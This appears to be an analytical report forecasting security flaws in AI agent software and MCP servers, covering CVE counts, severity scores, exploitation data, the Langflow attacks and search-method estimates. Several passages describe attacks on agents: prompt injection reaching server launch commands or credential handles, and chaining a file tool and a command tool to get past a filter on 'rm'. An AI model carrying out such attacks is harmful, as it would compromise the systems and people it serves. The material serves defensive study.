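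The distinction may matter for severity and repair. Of the 41 flaws, 51% are Critical. That share is 15.5 percentage points higher than for flaws in the surrounding software according to the abstract, but 28.8 points higher according to the results section. With 41 cases, neither figure is precise. Ma and colleagues also tested 20 combinations of AI repair agent and language model. The agents' success rate on the first attempt was on average 10.8% lower than for conventional flaws. Many patches either blocked the attack but broke a feature, or kept the feature but left the attack possible. If maintainers accept such incomplete patches, some flaws may lead to a second vulnerability record later.

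### The dispute over MCP's local transport

MCP clients can communicate with servers on the user's machine through STDIO, a transport named after the standard input and output streams that programs use to exchange text. The client starts the server by running a configured command. Cantina, a security company, found that MCP's official development kits for Python and TypeScript pass this command and its arguments to the operating system to start a new process.

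If the user wrote the configuration, the software should run the commands in it. But some products let people add MCP servers through a web page or an imported file. If such a product accepts any command, anyone who can reach the page can run programs on the machine that hosts the product.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* attributes the problem to an architectural decision in the kits rather than a traditional coding error, and argues that everyone who builds on the kits inherits it. The company made more than 30 reports to individual projects and ran commands on six live services. It wanted the kits to launch only commands on an approved list, or only servers declared in a manifest. OX had raised the matter repeatedly since November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000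 servers* (2026). Anthropic declined to change the design, calling the behaviour "expected" and saying that developers were responsible for checking the input.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy is based on similar reasoning. A malicious server can already run any code once someone has started it, so the policy doesn't require the kit to protect the client and server from each other. The project's *Security Best Practices* describe STDIO as "not inherently vulnerable", but require clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command and ask for approval.

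Anthropic's position is easy to defend for a single product. Any function that starts programs must accept the name of a program, and a developer who connects such a function to a public web form has made an ordinary mistake. OX's argument is based on many teams misusing the same kit in the same way. When that happens, a safer default would probably have prevented some of the flaws.

It is less clear that an approved list would have prevented most of them. Upsonic, one of the products in OX's table, already had such a list, and OX bypassed it through the arguments passed to permitted programs. Attackers also reach the launch command in different ways. They need an account to exploit the flaw in LiteLLM, a prompt injection for the code editor Windsurf, and a position between two communicating programs for DocsGPT. Attacks on all ten products end with the same step, but the developers would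 still have had several different mistakes to correct.

The CVE rules give products that share a component separate CVE numbers only if developers can use that component securely. Anthropic's view is that they can, so it leads to more CVEs than OX's for the same code.

The current CVE count is uncertain. OX announced ten CVEs, but its table lists only nine different numbers because CVE-2026-33224 appears beside both Bisheng and Jaaz. *Anthropic Built an RCE Into MCP and Called It "Expected Behavior"*, a personal blog post, counts fourteen by adding four CVEs that other people had reported earlier. OX also says the problem affects more than 200 open-source projects. One design decision could therefore appear in the data as one record, about a dozen, or hundreds if researchers work through all of those projects.

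Under the MCP project's policy, maintainers who receive a report about one development kit check with the maintainers of the others so that they can publish fixes and advisories together. A single discovery may therefore add several CVEs on the same day.

### The same mistake in unrelated servers

Developers can also repeat a mistake without sharing any code. Stanciuc reports that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each repaired a request-forgery flaw in an MCP server (*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, 2026). Each server built a web request from an address or path that the agent supplied, without checking where the request would go.

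Google's server for databases followed redirects freely and didn't check the destination's network address. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked the address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched anything. JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

One independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported all five. In May 2026 he had predicted that if the mistake had a structural cause, teams with no common code or owner would make it, and he regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes show that very different organisations make this mistake, but they can't establish how common it is, because he chose which servers to examine and a rate would also require the number he found sound.

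Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, proposes shared guidance on flaws that recur across MCP servers. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body. Syed goes too far in saying that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. The specification has many binding rules about access tokens, but those rules don't specify which addresses a server's tools may fetch.

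These flaws could produce five CVEs, since each of the five programs needed its own fix. Stanciuc gives a CVE number only for Google's, CVE-2026-14540, which scored 8.0. If the other four never receive numbers, a count of CVEs will include only one of the five flaws researchers found. The STDIO dispute has the opposite effect on the count, and a forecaster has no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

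### What MCP's authentication rules can reduce

MCP's designers have revised its rules for authentication and authorization (checking who a caller is and what it may do) in every version since the first. Dhamsania (2026) traces the changes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. The revised rules rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The program gets a token, a piece of text that proves its permission, from a login service called an authorization server.

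| Version | Main change | Defects it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules | None |
| March 2025 | An optional framework based on OAuth | Missing authentication on servers reached over a network |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token | Use of one server's token at another |
| November 2025 | Clients can request extra permissions when they need them | Tokens with excessive permissions |
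| July 2026 | Clients must check a login response's stated issuer and keep credentials tied to the issuer | Confusion between login services |

The first change addresses the defect with the widest consequences, but authorization is optional in both the March 2025 and current versions of the Model Context Protocol. Both versions also advise against using the authorization framework for STDIO servers. A developer can therefore follow the specification and publish a server with no login.

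Later revisions mostly refine the requirements for servers with a login. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog for November 2025 lists improvements to how clients find the right login service and ask for permissions in stages. Under the July 2026 changelog, clients must check the issuer's name if the response contains one, but login services are only advised to include it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in that version, none fundamentally new in concept. All six apply long-established OAuth practice to MCP.

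Better authentication would remove only a small part of the flaws in the GitHub data. Of the 295 advisories, between 6 and 11 (2% to 4%) are labeled as missing authentication (CWE-306). Shifat and colleagues found six in their sample of 100, and the label isn't among the ten most common, so at most 11 advisories have it. Related errors in checking permissions would add some more. The OWASP list of MCP risks, which reflects expert priorities, ranks mishandled tokens and exposed secrets first, as Dhamsania reports. A forecast of defect types based on that ranking would probably overestimate token problems and underestimate injection.

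The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) treats weak authentication and access control as separate threats from unchecked input and from the failure to distinguish data from instructions. MCP's revisions deal mainly with authentication and access control, so developers still have to prevent command injection, path traversal, unsafe deserialization and request forgery in their own code. Requiring a login doesn't prevent attacks by users who have accounts, as the LiteLLM flaw shows, or attacks through planted instructions, because the agent that follows them already holds a valid token. MCP's rules also don't cover a product's own web pages, through which strangers could reach the launch command in several of OX's cases.

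Login code can also contain flaws. To find the login service, a client fetches addresses that the server supplies, and the *Security Best Practices* warn that a malicious server can use this step for request forgery. The client may then open a login page at another address that the server supplies. Opening it through the command line without checks can allow command injection. Wider use of authentication could therefore reduce one type of defect but add to these two.

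The July 2026 version has a similar trade-off outside authentication. It removed sessions, which were lasting connections between a client and a server, so attackers can no longer steal session identifiers. Servers that need to remember something between calls now give the client a handle, a short piece of text that passes through the conversation. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) points out that an attacker may be able to read or insert a handle through prompt injection, so servers have to check on every request that the caller is allowed to use it. Kale also expects cross-site scripting in MCP Apps, a feature that lets servers send interactive pages for the client to display.

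Any reduction will take time to appear in the records. All four main development kits supported the July version by the end of its first day, according to Kale, but releasing a new kit doesn't change existing servers, and Dhamsania expects many from the first year to retain outdated assumptions. New servers may soon outnumber the older ones. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the kits a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Stricter rules could raise the count at first, because a researcher who finds a server that accepts another server's token can now cite the requirement it breaks.

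## How severe are they, and how many are exploited?

About 65% of the flaws in GitHub's advisories for AI-related packages are High or Critical. Attackers exploit a much smaller share of flaws. Across all software, VulnCheck recorded roughly one newly exploited flaw for every 70 CVEs published in the first half of 2026. Severe flaws have also increased faster than exploited ones, so the two need separate forecasts.

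### Severity in the two main datasets

Shifat and colleagues report severity separately for six software ecosystems. The table shows the totals across all six alongside figures for the AI-related CVEs studied by Girnus and colleagues, whose data cover 2018 to 2025.

| Severity | GitHub advisories (Shifat and colleagues) | Scored AI-related CVEs (Girnus and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 59 (20%) | 360 (11%) |
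| High | 133 (45%) | 1,233 (38%) |
| Medium or Moderate | 86 (29%) | 1,397 (43%) |
| Low | 18 (6%) | 267 (8%) |
| Total | 296 | 3,257 |

High and Critical flaws make up 65% of the first column and 48.9% of the second. The share is 62% for Python packages and 77% for JavaScript packages on npm, the two largest ecosystems in GitHub's data. The first column sums to 296 instead of 295, presumably because one advisory covers packages in two ecosystems.

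Much of the gap between 65% and 48.9% probably comes from hardware. GPU drivers and similar products make up half of TrendAI's records and have the lowest share of severe flaws among its eight categories, while GitHub's advisories cover only software packages.

Neither study gives the share of all CVEs from the same period that were rated High or Critical, so their figures can't show whether flaws in AI software are more severe than those in other software. A fair comparison would also need the same version of CVSS and a similar mix of scoring organisations.

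### How missing scores change the shares

Only 53.5% of TrendAI's 6,086 AI-related CVEs had a severity score. The 1,593 rated High or Critical are 48.9% of the scored CVEs and 26.2% of the total, though TrendAI's summary once gives 26.2% as the share of scored CVEs. The true share of severe CVEs is between 26.2%, if none of the unscored ones are severe, and 72.7%, if all of them are. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the missing scores.

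TrendAI's shares for individual categories appear to include the unscored CVEs. TrendAI reports that 40.5% of agentic AI flaws, 38.2% of MCP flaws and 46.5% of AI supply-chain flaws are High or Critical. These percentages match 147 of 363, 39 of 102 and 53 of 114, where each denominator is the category's full count. All eight category shares are also below 48.9%, which would be odd if they covered only scored CVEs.

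When unscored CVEs are counted, 40.5% of agentic AI CVEs are rated High or Critical, compared with 26.2% for AI as a whole, so flaws in agents look more severe than average. The figure for AI as a whole rises to 48.9% when unscored CVEs are left out, and comparing that with 40.5% would make flaws in agents look milder. If agentic CVEs had scores as often as other AI-related CVEs, about 76% of the scored ones would be High or Critical. That estimate is only a rough guide because TrendAI doesn't publish the scoring rate for each category.

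Missing scores became a larger problem in April 2026, when NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in the NVD. Annual submissions to the database had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to CISA figures in Greig's *Google* (2026), on the news site The Record. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier. In August, NIST asked for outside advice on modernising the database, as Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek note in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*.

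Most agent frameworks and MCP servers are small open-source projects that are unlikely to count as federal or critical software, so NIST will seldom score their flaws unless attackers exploit them. When NIST doesn't score a flaw, any score has to come from the CNA that publishes the record. Some CNAs score only under CVSS version 4.0, as GitHub did for the `git_diff` flaw, whose version 3.1 score came from NIST. TrendAI counted only version 3 scores, so a repeat of its study for 2026 could find more unscored CVEs even if CNAs scored as diligently as before.

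The scores that NIST still adds will also be a biased sample. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-0770* (2026) shows that this Langflow flaw became public on 23 January 2026. CISA added it to its KEV catalogue on 21 July, and the NVD added a score of 9.8 the next day. The timing fits the new policy of prioritising flaws with evidence of attacks. If exploited flaws get NVD scores and similar unexploited ones don't, an average of NVD scores will make agent software look more dangerous than it is.

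### Whether severity is rising

The number of severe AI vulnerabilities, which TrendAI describes as accelerating, rose from 484 in 2024 to 641 in 2025. But it grew slightly more slowly than the number of AI-related CVEs overall, and the number of Critical flaws fell.

| TrendAI's AI-related CVEs | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 141 | 124 | −12% |
| High | 343 | 517 | +51% |
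| All, including unscored | 1,583 | 2,130 | +35% |

High and Critical flaws together went from 30.6% of the total to 30.1%, so these data show no increase in typical severity.

Kaspersky's more recent figures show the number of Critical flaws in AI services rising while their share of all flaws fell. *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reports 935 flaws in the second quarter of 2026, of which 119 (13%) were Critical. That was almost five times the number of Critical flaws in the fourth quarter of 2025, which implies that about 25% of the roughly 94 flaws in that earlier quarter were Critical.

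More searching can produce this pattern without any change in the software. Suppose a group of programs contains 40 Critical flaws and 400 lesser ones. Researchers with limited time look first for the mistakes that would do most damage, and find 10 Critical flaws and 30 others. The Critical share is 25%. Cheaper tools then let them examine all the code, and they find another 20 Critical flaws and 140 others. Twice as many Critical flaws have come to light, but the Critical share has halved to 12.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

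Missing scores could also explain Kaspersky's result. Its second quarter began in April, when NIST changed its policy. If about half of the 935 records had no score and Kaspersky counted them as not Critical, then Critical flaws would still make up about a quarter of the scored records. That would account for the whole decline, provided nearly all the records from late 2025 had scores. Half is plausible, since 46.5% of TrendAI's records had no score. OpenClaw's 200 or more CVEs may also have changed the mix of vulnerabilities.

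The rise in the number of Critical flaws is more reliable than the fall in their share, because missing scores can make the count too low but not too high. The number of severe flaws has also risen in software generally. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 High and Critical CVEs in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before April. A forecaster should therefore predict the number of severe flaws separately from their share, and expect the number to rise and the share to fall when more effort goes into finding flaws.

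### What a CVSS score leaves out

Public databases usually show a CVSS base score, which rates a flaw's severity without considering any particular installation. The harm from a flaw in an agent, however, depends heavily on what the owner has allowed the agent to do.

CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in OpenClaw's interface, which read a connection address from a web link, connected to it automatically and sent the user's access token to whoever controlled the address. Kaspersky points out that the consequences depend on what the token permits, and that in some configurations an attacker could then compromise the computer running the agent. The base score is the same whether the agent can only read a calendar or can run any command.

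CVSS version 3 records whether an attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component, and version 4 rates the damage to other systems separately. Organisations can also recalculate a score for their own circumstances. But the base score has no metric for which tools an agent may call or whether a person has to approve each call.

A CVSS score can be too low. CVE-2026-33497 lets an attacker read files on a Langflow server without logging in. GitHub scored it 8.7 under version 4.0 and the NVD scored it 7.5 under version 3.1, so neither rated it Critical. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) explains that one of the readable files holds the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. With that key, an attacker can log in as the administrator and use every model account, database and document store connected to the server.

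A severity score can also be too high for a particular installation. CVE-2026-55255, which allows someone with a Langflow account to run another user's workflow, has a score of 9.9 according to Qualys' *CISA Warns About Langflow Authorization Bypass Vulnerability Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). The harm would be small on a server whose workflows only summarise public web pages.

Vulnerability ratings can be misleading even about whether an attacker needs an account. Langflow has an automatic login setting that makes visitors superusers without asking for a password. It was still on by default in version 1.12.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). If the setting is left on, anyone who can connect to the server may be able to exploit a flaw that officially requires an account.

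### How often attackers use published flaws

VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026). That equals 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

Other organisations count fewer exploited flaws, and their counts grow at different rates. AhnLab's *Attack Technique Trend Report for Q2 2026* (2026) gives figures for CISA's catalogue, and Greig reports a count by Google's threat-intelligence group.

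| Count | Period | Exploited flaws | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's KEV catalogue | January to June 2026 | 495 | Ratio to new CVEs fell from 1.9% to 1.4% |
| CISA's KEV catalogue | April to June 2026 | 75 | Up about 27% from a year earlier |
| Google | January to August 2026 | 141 | 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's monthly average rose by 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research unit, found that published CVEs rose by 105% in a year while additions to CISA's KEV catalogue rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). KEV additions per new CVE therefore fell by about a third.

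Talos argues that attackers need only enough exploitable flaws to reach their targets, and can use the same ones against many organisations. A KEV catalogue lists each exploited flaw once, however many attacks use it. Microsoft published 1,415 advisories in October 2026, and by mid-month Talos knew of attacks on only one of those flaws.

Timing explains part of the fall in the ratio, because flaws exploited in a given half-year often became public earlier. The median delay between a CVE's publication and its entry in VulnCheck's KEV list was 80 days in early 2026, down from 120 days in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). When publication suddenly increases, some of the exploitation follows months later, so the ratio would fall for a while even if attackers eventually exploited the same proportion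 of flaws as before.

Timing is probably only part of the explanation. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that this number had held steady while the number of published CVEs grew. The delay affects early exploitation less, so the steady count suggests that attackers are also using a smaller proportion of new flaws.

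Flaws found with AI have been exploited at a similar rate so far. Garrity found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. With only 14 cases, an underlying rate between about 0.7% and 2.2% would fit the data. The 1.3% is also not quite comparable with the 1.4% for all software, because it covers a fixed group of flaws, many of them recent, and can only rise as attackers exploit more of them.

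Attackers quickly exploited one of the AI-found flaws, CVE-2026-1731, which an autonomous research agent discovered in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven days.

During a surge in discovery, multiplying a predicted number of CVEs by last year's exploitation ratio would overestimate the number of exploited flaws. The recent number of exploited flaws, with a moderate allowance for growth, is a better starting point for a forecast.

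### Agent software in the KEV catalogues

Garrity found that 28 of the 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or 5.7%, were in AI products. Content management systems, the programs behind many websites, had 163. TrendAI's broad definition put AI at 4.4% of all CVEs in 2025, so on this rough comparison attackers don't seem to favour AI products much. Only some of the 28 flaws are in agent software, because the count covers tools for building models and for spreading work across machines as well as agents and workflow software.

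Langflow accounts for many of the known exploited flaws in agent software. VulnCheck had found as many as 12 in it since 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026). Forkast (2026) dates one of them to before 2026 and the other 11 to 2026. The Hacker News also reports that CISA's KEV catalogue contained six Langflow flaws on 30 October 2026. CISA's catalogue therefore lists at least six exploited flaws across all agent software, and VulnCheck's probably lists at least 12.

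*The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, from the security company Expel, gives a higher estimate for AI software. It puts the "actual AI exploitation risk" at 4.2% among more than 1,250 CVEs. If that is the share with evidence of attacks, it amounts to about 52 flaws. The 4.2% is three times VulnCheck's ratio for all software, but the two measures differ because Expel's covers a chosen set of 50 product types and isn't limited to flaws first exploited in one half-year.

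These counts are so small that a single product can largely determine them. Forecasting how many agent-software flaws will be in CISA's catalogue at the end of 2027 requires estimating how long attackers will keep targeting Langflow and whether they will turn to another product that is as widely exposed. The total number of CVEs in agent software would be much less informative.

### The Langflow case

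Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting components on a screen. CrowdSec describes Langflow servers that start as internal prototypes and later become reachable from the internet, often with no security team looking after them. These servers hold passwords and keys for other services, and several of their functions run code, so a single flaw can give an attacker extensive access.

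The first known exploited flaw, CVE-2025-3248, let anyone who could reach the server run code on it through a function that checks code submitted by users. The flaw became public on 7 April 2025, and CISA added it to its KEV catalogue 28 days later, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). VulnCheck labelled the flaw as missing authentication, and NIST labelled it as code injection.

The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* (2026) describes CVE-2026-5027, which lets attackers write files anywhere on the server, as the third Langflow flaw exploited in 2026. CISA had not listed it a week after the first reports of attacks. Tenable, a security company, had told Langflow's maintainers about the flaw in January. The fix itself seems to have taken about three months, because CrowdSec dates version 1.9.0, which contains it, to 14 April, though The Stack says the maintainers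 took six months to acknowledge and fix the flaw.

Some flaws in AI packages have no fix when they become public. In Shifat and colleagues' table, 59 of the 296 entries were still unresolved when the researchers collected their data.

CISA added three Langflow flaws to its KEV catalogue within a month. It added CVE-2026-55255 on 7 July, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026), and CVE-2026-0770 on 21 July. It added CVE-2026-9198 on 4 August, according to Field Effect's *Langflow vulnerability chain active exploitation* (2026). This third flaw lets a stranger take over a server that uses the default settings, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*.

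The delay before a flaw enters CISA's catalogue varies widely. CVE-2026-0770 entered 179 days after publication, compared with 28 days for CVE-2025-3248. Working attack code for CVE-2026-0770 had appeared in Exploit-DB, a public collection, on 29 May. A forecast with a fixed closing date would miss some flaws that were already being exploited.

Publishing easy-to-use attack code may matter more than publishing the flaw. GitHub published its advisory for CVE-2026-33497 on 20 March, and CrowdSec saw little activity until somebody released a template for an automated scanner on 13 July. The first matching request reached its network on 19 August. By the end of the month, requests had come from 275 internet addresses, most of them in one Amazon data-centre region. CrowdSec can't tell whether any attempt succeeded, and it warns that one attacker may have used many of the addresses.

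VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks using three other Langflow flaws, according to The Hacker News. Some attackers installed software that harvested passwords or mined cryptocurrency. On 30 August VulnCheck began to see attacks through CVE-2026-0768, in which attackers searched for keys to OpenAI and Amazon accounts. Kaspersky placed a Langflow flaw among the ten vulnerabilities that advanced, often state-linked groups exploited most in the second quarter, and called its use one of the first cases of such a group attacking AI technology.

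By October, attacking Langflow required little skill. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reported that Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and carrying out attacks, had added six modules for the program. Five exploit Critical flaws, one of which has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Attackers had also made 1,423 attempts since 19 September to exploit another flaw, CVE-2026-105740.

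On 28 October IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published a bulletin that covers four more flaws:

| Flaw | IBM's score | Account needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | An attacker bypasses authentication |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | An attacker runs code |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes | Langflow's AI assistant produces code that runs system commands |
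| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | An attacker obtains poorly protected credentials |

The four flaws affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and IBM's only remedy was an upgrade to 1.13.0. IBM published CVE records for 29 other Langflow flaws on 29 October. Neither of the two Critical flaws was in CISA's KEV catalogue on 30 October, according to The Hacker News, although a Metasploit module already used the first of them to list the tools on a server.

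IBM describes one of the four as an "incomplete remediation" of an earlier problem with automatic login. Version 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default, which should make new installations harder to attack. Older servers will remain exposed until their owners upgrade, which some take a long time to do. Posts that Intruder collected in November 2026 describe attacks through CVE-2025-3248, 19 months after its publication.

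## How many flaws remain unreported?

Two research teams that searched MCP servers and checked the results by hand found about one flaw per server. At that rate, 10,000 servers would contain about 10,000 flaws, more than 100 times the 95 MCP CVEs that Girnus and colleagues counted for 2025. A stricter definition of a flaw reduces the total to the hundreds, still several times that annual count.

### What searches of the code have found

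Static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, takes the least effort of any way to search for flaws. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) applied static-analysis tools to 222 Python MCP servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars (user bookmarks). The tools reported 15,962 weaknesses, or 72 per server. The paper gives no false-positive rate and describes no manual check of the alerts. A language model drafted 54 of the search rules, and the team tested whether the rules ran reliably, not how often they were right. The 72 is therefore a count of alerts, many of which may not be exploitable.

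Manual checking can remove most AI-generated vulnerability reports. In *Hunt Them All*, TrendAI researchers Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent read 19,077 MCP repositories. It reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass with the same model kept just over 15,000. A different model reviewed a random 2,287 of these and kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser checked all 438 by hand and confirmed 93. The other 79% were wrong, irrelevant or unlikely to matter.

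They estimate a total of about 770 exploitable flaws by applying the confirmation rate of 4.1% (93 of 2,287) to 19,000 repositories. But 4.1% is the share of candidate flaws that were confirmed, so it should be applied to the 15,000 candidates, which gives about 610 flaws, or 3.2 per 100 repositories. In their most pessimistic case, the last AI review missed 40% of the genuine flaws, which would raise the estimate from 610 to about 1,020.

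*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a program that also looks for flaws that arise only when an attacker combines several tools. For example, a server may have a command tool that refuses the deletion command `rm`, and a file tool that writes whatever it receives. An attacker can use the file tool to write a script containing `rm`, then have the command tool run it.

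SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers. Analysts used an isolated machine to try to reproduce all 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers, and succeeded with 124. The 26 failures (17%) include some reports they couldn't test without a login or a storage service. The sample implies about 12,500 reproducible flaws across all 10,121 servers. Applying the 83% success rate to every report would give 22,400, because SCAN-MCP made 2.7 reports per server overall but only 1.5 in the sample. Several reports may also describe the same defect, so the lower estimate is safer.

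Fuzzing means running a program on many hostile inputs and observing what it does. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) fuzzed the tools on 273 MCP servers and found 508 candidate flaws. After they removed 103 false reports (20%) and 152 duplicates, 253 flaws remained, affecting 343 tools on 118 servers. Most tools were tested for only 60 seconds. Longer runs on 34 of the servers found 22 of the 253 flaws, so longer runs on the other 239 servers would probably have found more.

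*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strictest test. To confirm a flaw, its program had to write an ordinary-language prompt that led an AI agent to choose the vulnerable tool and cause a visible effect. The program confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, looking only for command injection, request forgery and path traversal. In a benchmark, it raised no false alarms on 130 servers without vulnerabilities and missed 7.7% of 130 vulnerable ones. That figure understates the miss rate because the program itself had found the flaws in 67 of the vulnerable servers. If all ten misses were among the other 63, it missed 16% of the flaws that other people had found.

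For *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues gathered 221 known vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent applications, an average of 4.4 each. They used CVE records, project advisories and GitHub issues (public discussions of problems in a project). They didn't search the code, so their count includes only flaws that other people had already noticed.

| Study | Code examined | Check on the findings | False or unconfirmed | Flaws per 100 servers, repositories or applications |
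|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 MCP servers | None described | Unknown | 7,190 alerts |
| Shen and colleagues | 50 agent applications | Collection of existing reports | Not applicable | 442 |
| Zha and colleagues | 100 MCP servers | Reproduction by hand | 17% | 124 |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 MCP servers | Reproduction by hand | 20% | 93 |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 19,077 MCP repositories | Manual review of a sample | 79% | About 3 |
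| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 MCP repositories | Working exploit through an AI agent | 0% in a benchmark | 0.27 |

### Why the rates differ

Even without the unconfirmed alerts, the rates for MCP servers differ by a factor of more than 450. The choice of servers explains part of this. Ananto and colleagues started with 1,404 repositories that offered tools, but only 482 installed successfully and listed their tools, and only 273 had a working tool that wasn't blocked by a missing password or service. They ran VIPER-MCP on those 273 servers and confirmed 11 exploits, or 4 per 100 servers. That is 15 times the rate in the much larger crawl by Sun and colleagues. The larger crawl probably included many programs that barely work, though differences in set-up may also have contributed to the gap.

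The studies also cover different defects. Of the 253 flaws that ToFu found, 115 involve a tool returning hostile text unchanged, and 58 let an attacker forge entries in a program's log. Many developers would consider these minor. Only 74, or 27 per 100 servers, are of the three types that VIPER-MCP covers. VIPER-MCP found 4 per 100 on the same servers, because its prompts must get an agent to send the harmful input. On one server, the agent tried a harmless public web address, so VIPER-MCP confirmed nothing. ToFu sent hundreds of hostile addresses directly to that server and found the flaw.

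Researchers disagree about what counts as a flaw. One server has a tool for running AppleScript, Apple's language for automating a Mac. VIPER-MCP's agent used the tool to print a system file and recorded this as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because running scripts is the tool's purpose. Four of VIPER-MCP's 11 exploits on the 273 servers were like this, even though Sun and colleagues say they exclude tools designed for such operations.

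Oliveira and Fiser rejected 56% of their 438 reports as irrelevant in context, for instance because the server runs locally and an attacker who could reach it would already have a more serious way in. They accept that some of these flaws might still be exploitable. Counting all the rejected reports would raise the rate from about 3 to about 12 per 100 repositories. Oliveira and Fiser also ignored missing authentication and authorization, which make up 46% of the alerts in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

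Flaws per thousand lines of code would be a fairer measure because servers vary in size, but the studies count only servers and tools. Zha and colleagues confirmed 16 flaws per 100 tools. Ananto and colleagues found 7 per 100 across all 3,405 tools on their servers, or about 17 per 100 across the roughly 1,500 that ToFu could run. The close match between 16 and 17 is partly luck, because the two methods are very different.

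### Flaws that belong to other software

Securin, a security company, scanned 2,518 MCP repositories and reported 6,802 different CVEs, more than 70 times TrendAI's count of MCP CVEs for 2025. Most of the difference comes from Securin counting flaws in general-purpose software that the servers use. One of its most common entries, CVE-2010-4756, is a flaw in a basic Linux library. It appears in 868 of the servers and was numbered 14 years before MCP was released. Another, CVE-2022-0563, affects a standard set of Linux utilities and appears in 350.

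MCP servers inherit these flaws from the systems and libraries they run on. Anyone who installs a server needs to know about them, but they don't help forecast new CVEs for agent software. Each already has a CVE under another product's name, so a thousand new servers with the same library would add no entries to the CVE list. A count should include a CVE only if the affected product is itself agent software.

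Securin also describes 6,802 CVEs as nearly three per server. Dividing the number of different CVEs by the number of servers doesn't give the average per server, because the same CVE can appear on hundreds of servers. Securin's claim that 70% of the repositories contain exploitable command injection is also doubtful, because the company describes no manual check and Ananto and colleagues confirmed only three such flaws on 273 servers.

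### Estimating what every search missed

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, biologists tag and release some animals, then later count the tagged animals in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with bringing the method to software inspection, where each inspector's list of defects serves as a catch.

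Suppose search A finds 60 flaws and search B finds 40, with 12 in common. (These numbers are invented.) A found 12 of B's 40 flaws, or 30%. If the searches are independent, A should also have found about 30% of all the flaws, so the total is about 60 / 0.3 = 200. In general, if the searches find n1 and n2 flaws, with m in common:

> estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

The two searches found 88 different flaws between them (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves about 112 that neither found.

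The formula works only if every flaw is equally likely to be found. In practice, some flaws are obvious and others take an unusual input or several steps to trigger. Suppose there are 50 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each search finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones.

| Invented case | Flaws that exist | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
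| Hard | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 250 | 60 | 60 | 34 |

The formula gives 60 × 60 / 34, or about 106, but the true total is 250. Both searches find mostly easy flaws, so their lists overlap heavily, which makes the searches seem nearly complete. Estimating the easy and hard flaws separately would give the correct totals of 50 and 200, but a researcher rarely knows in advance which flaws are hard to find.

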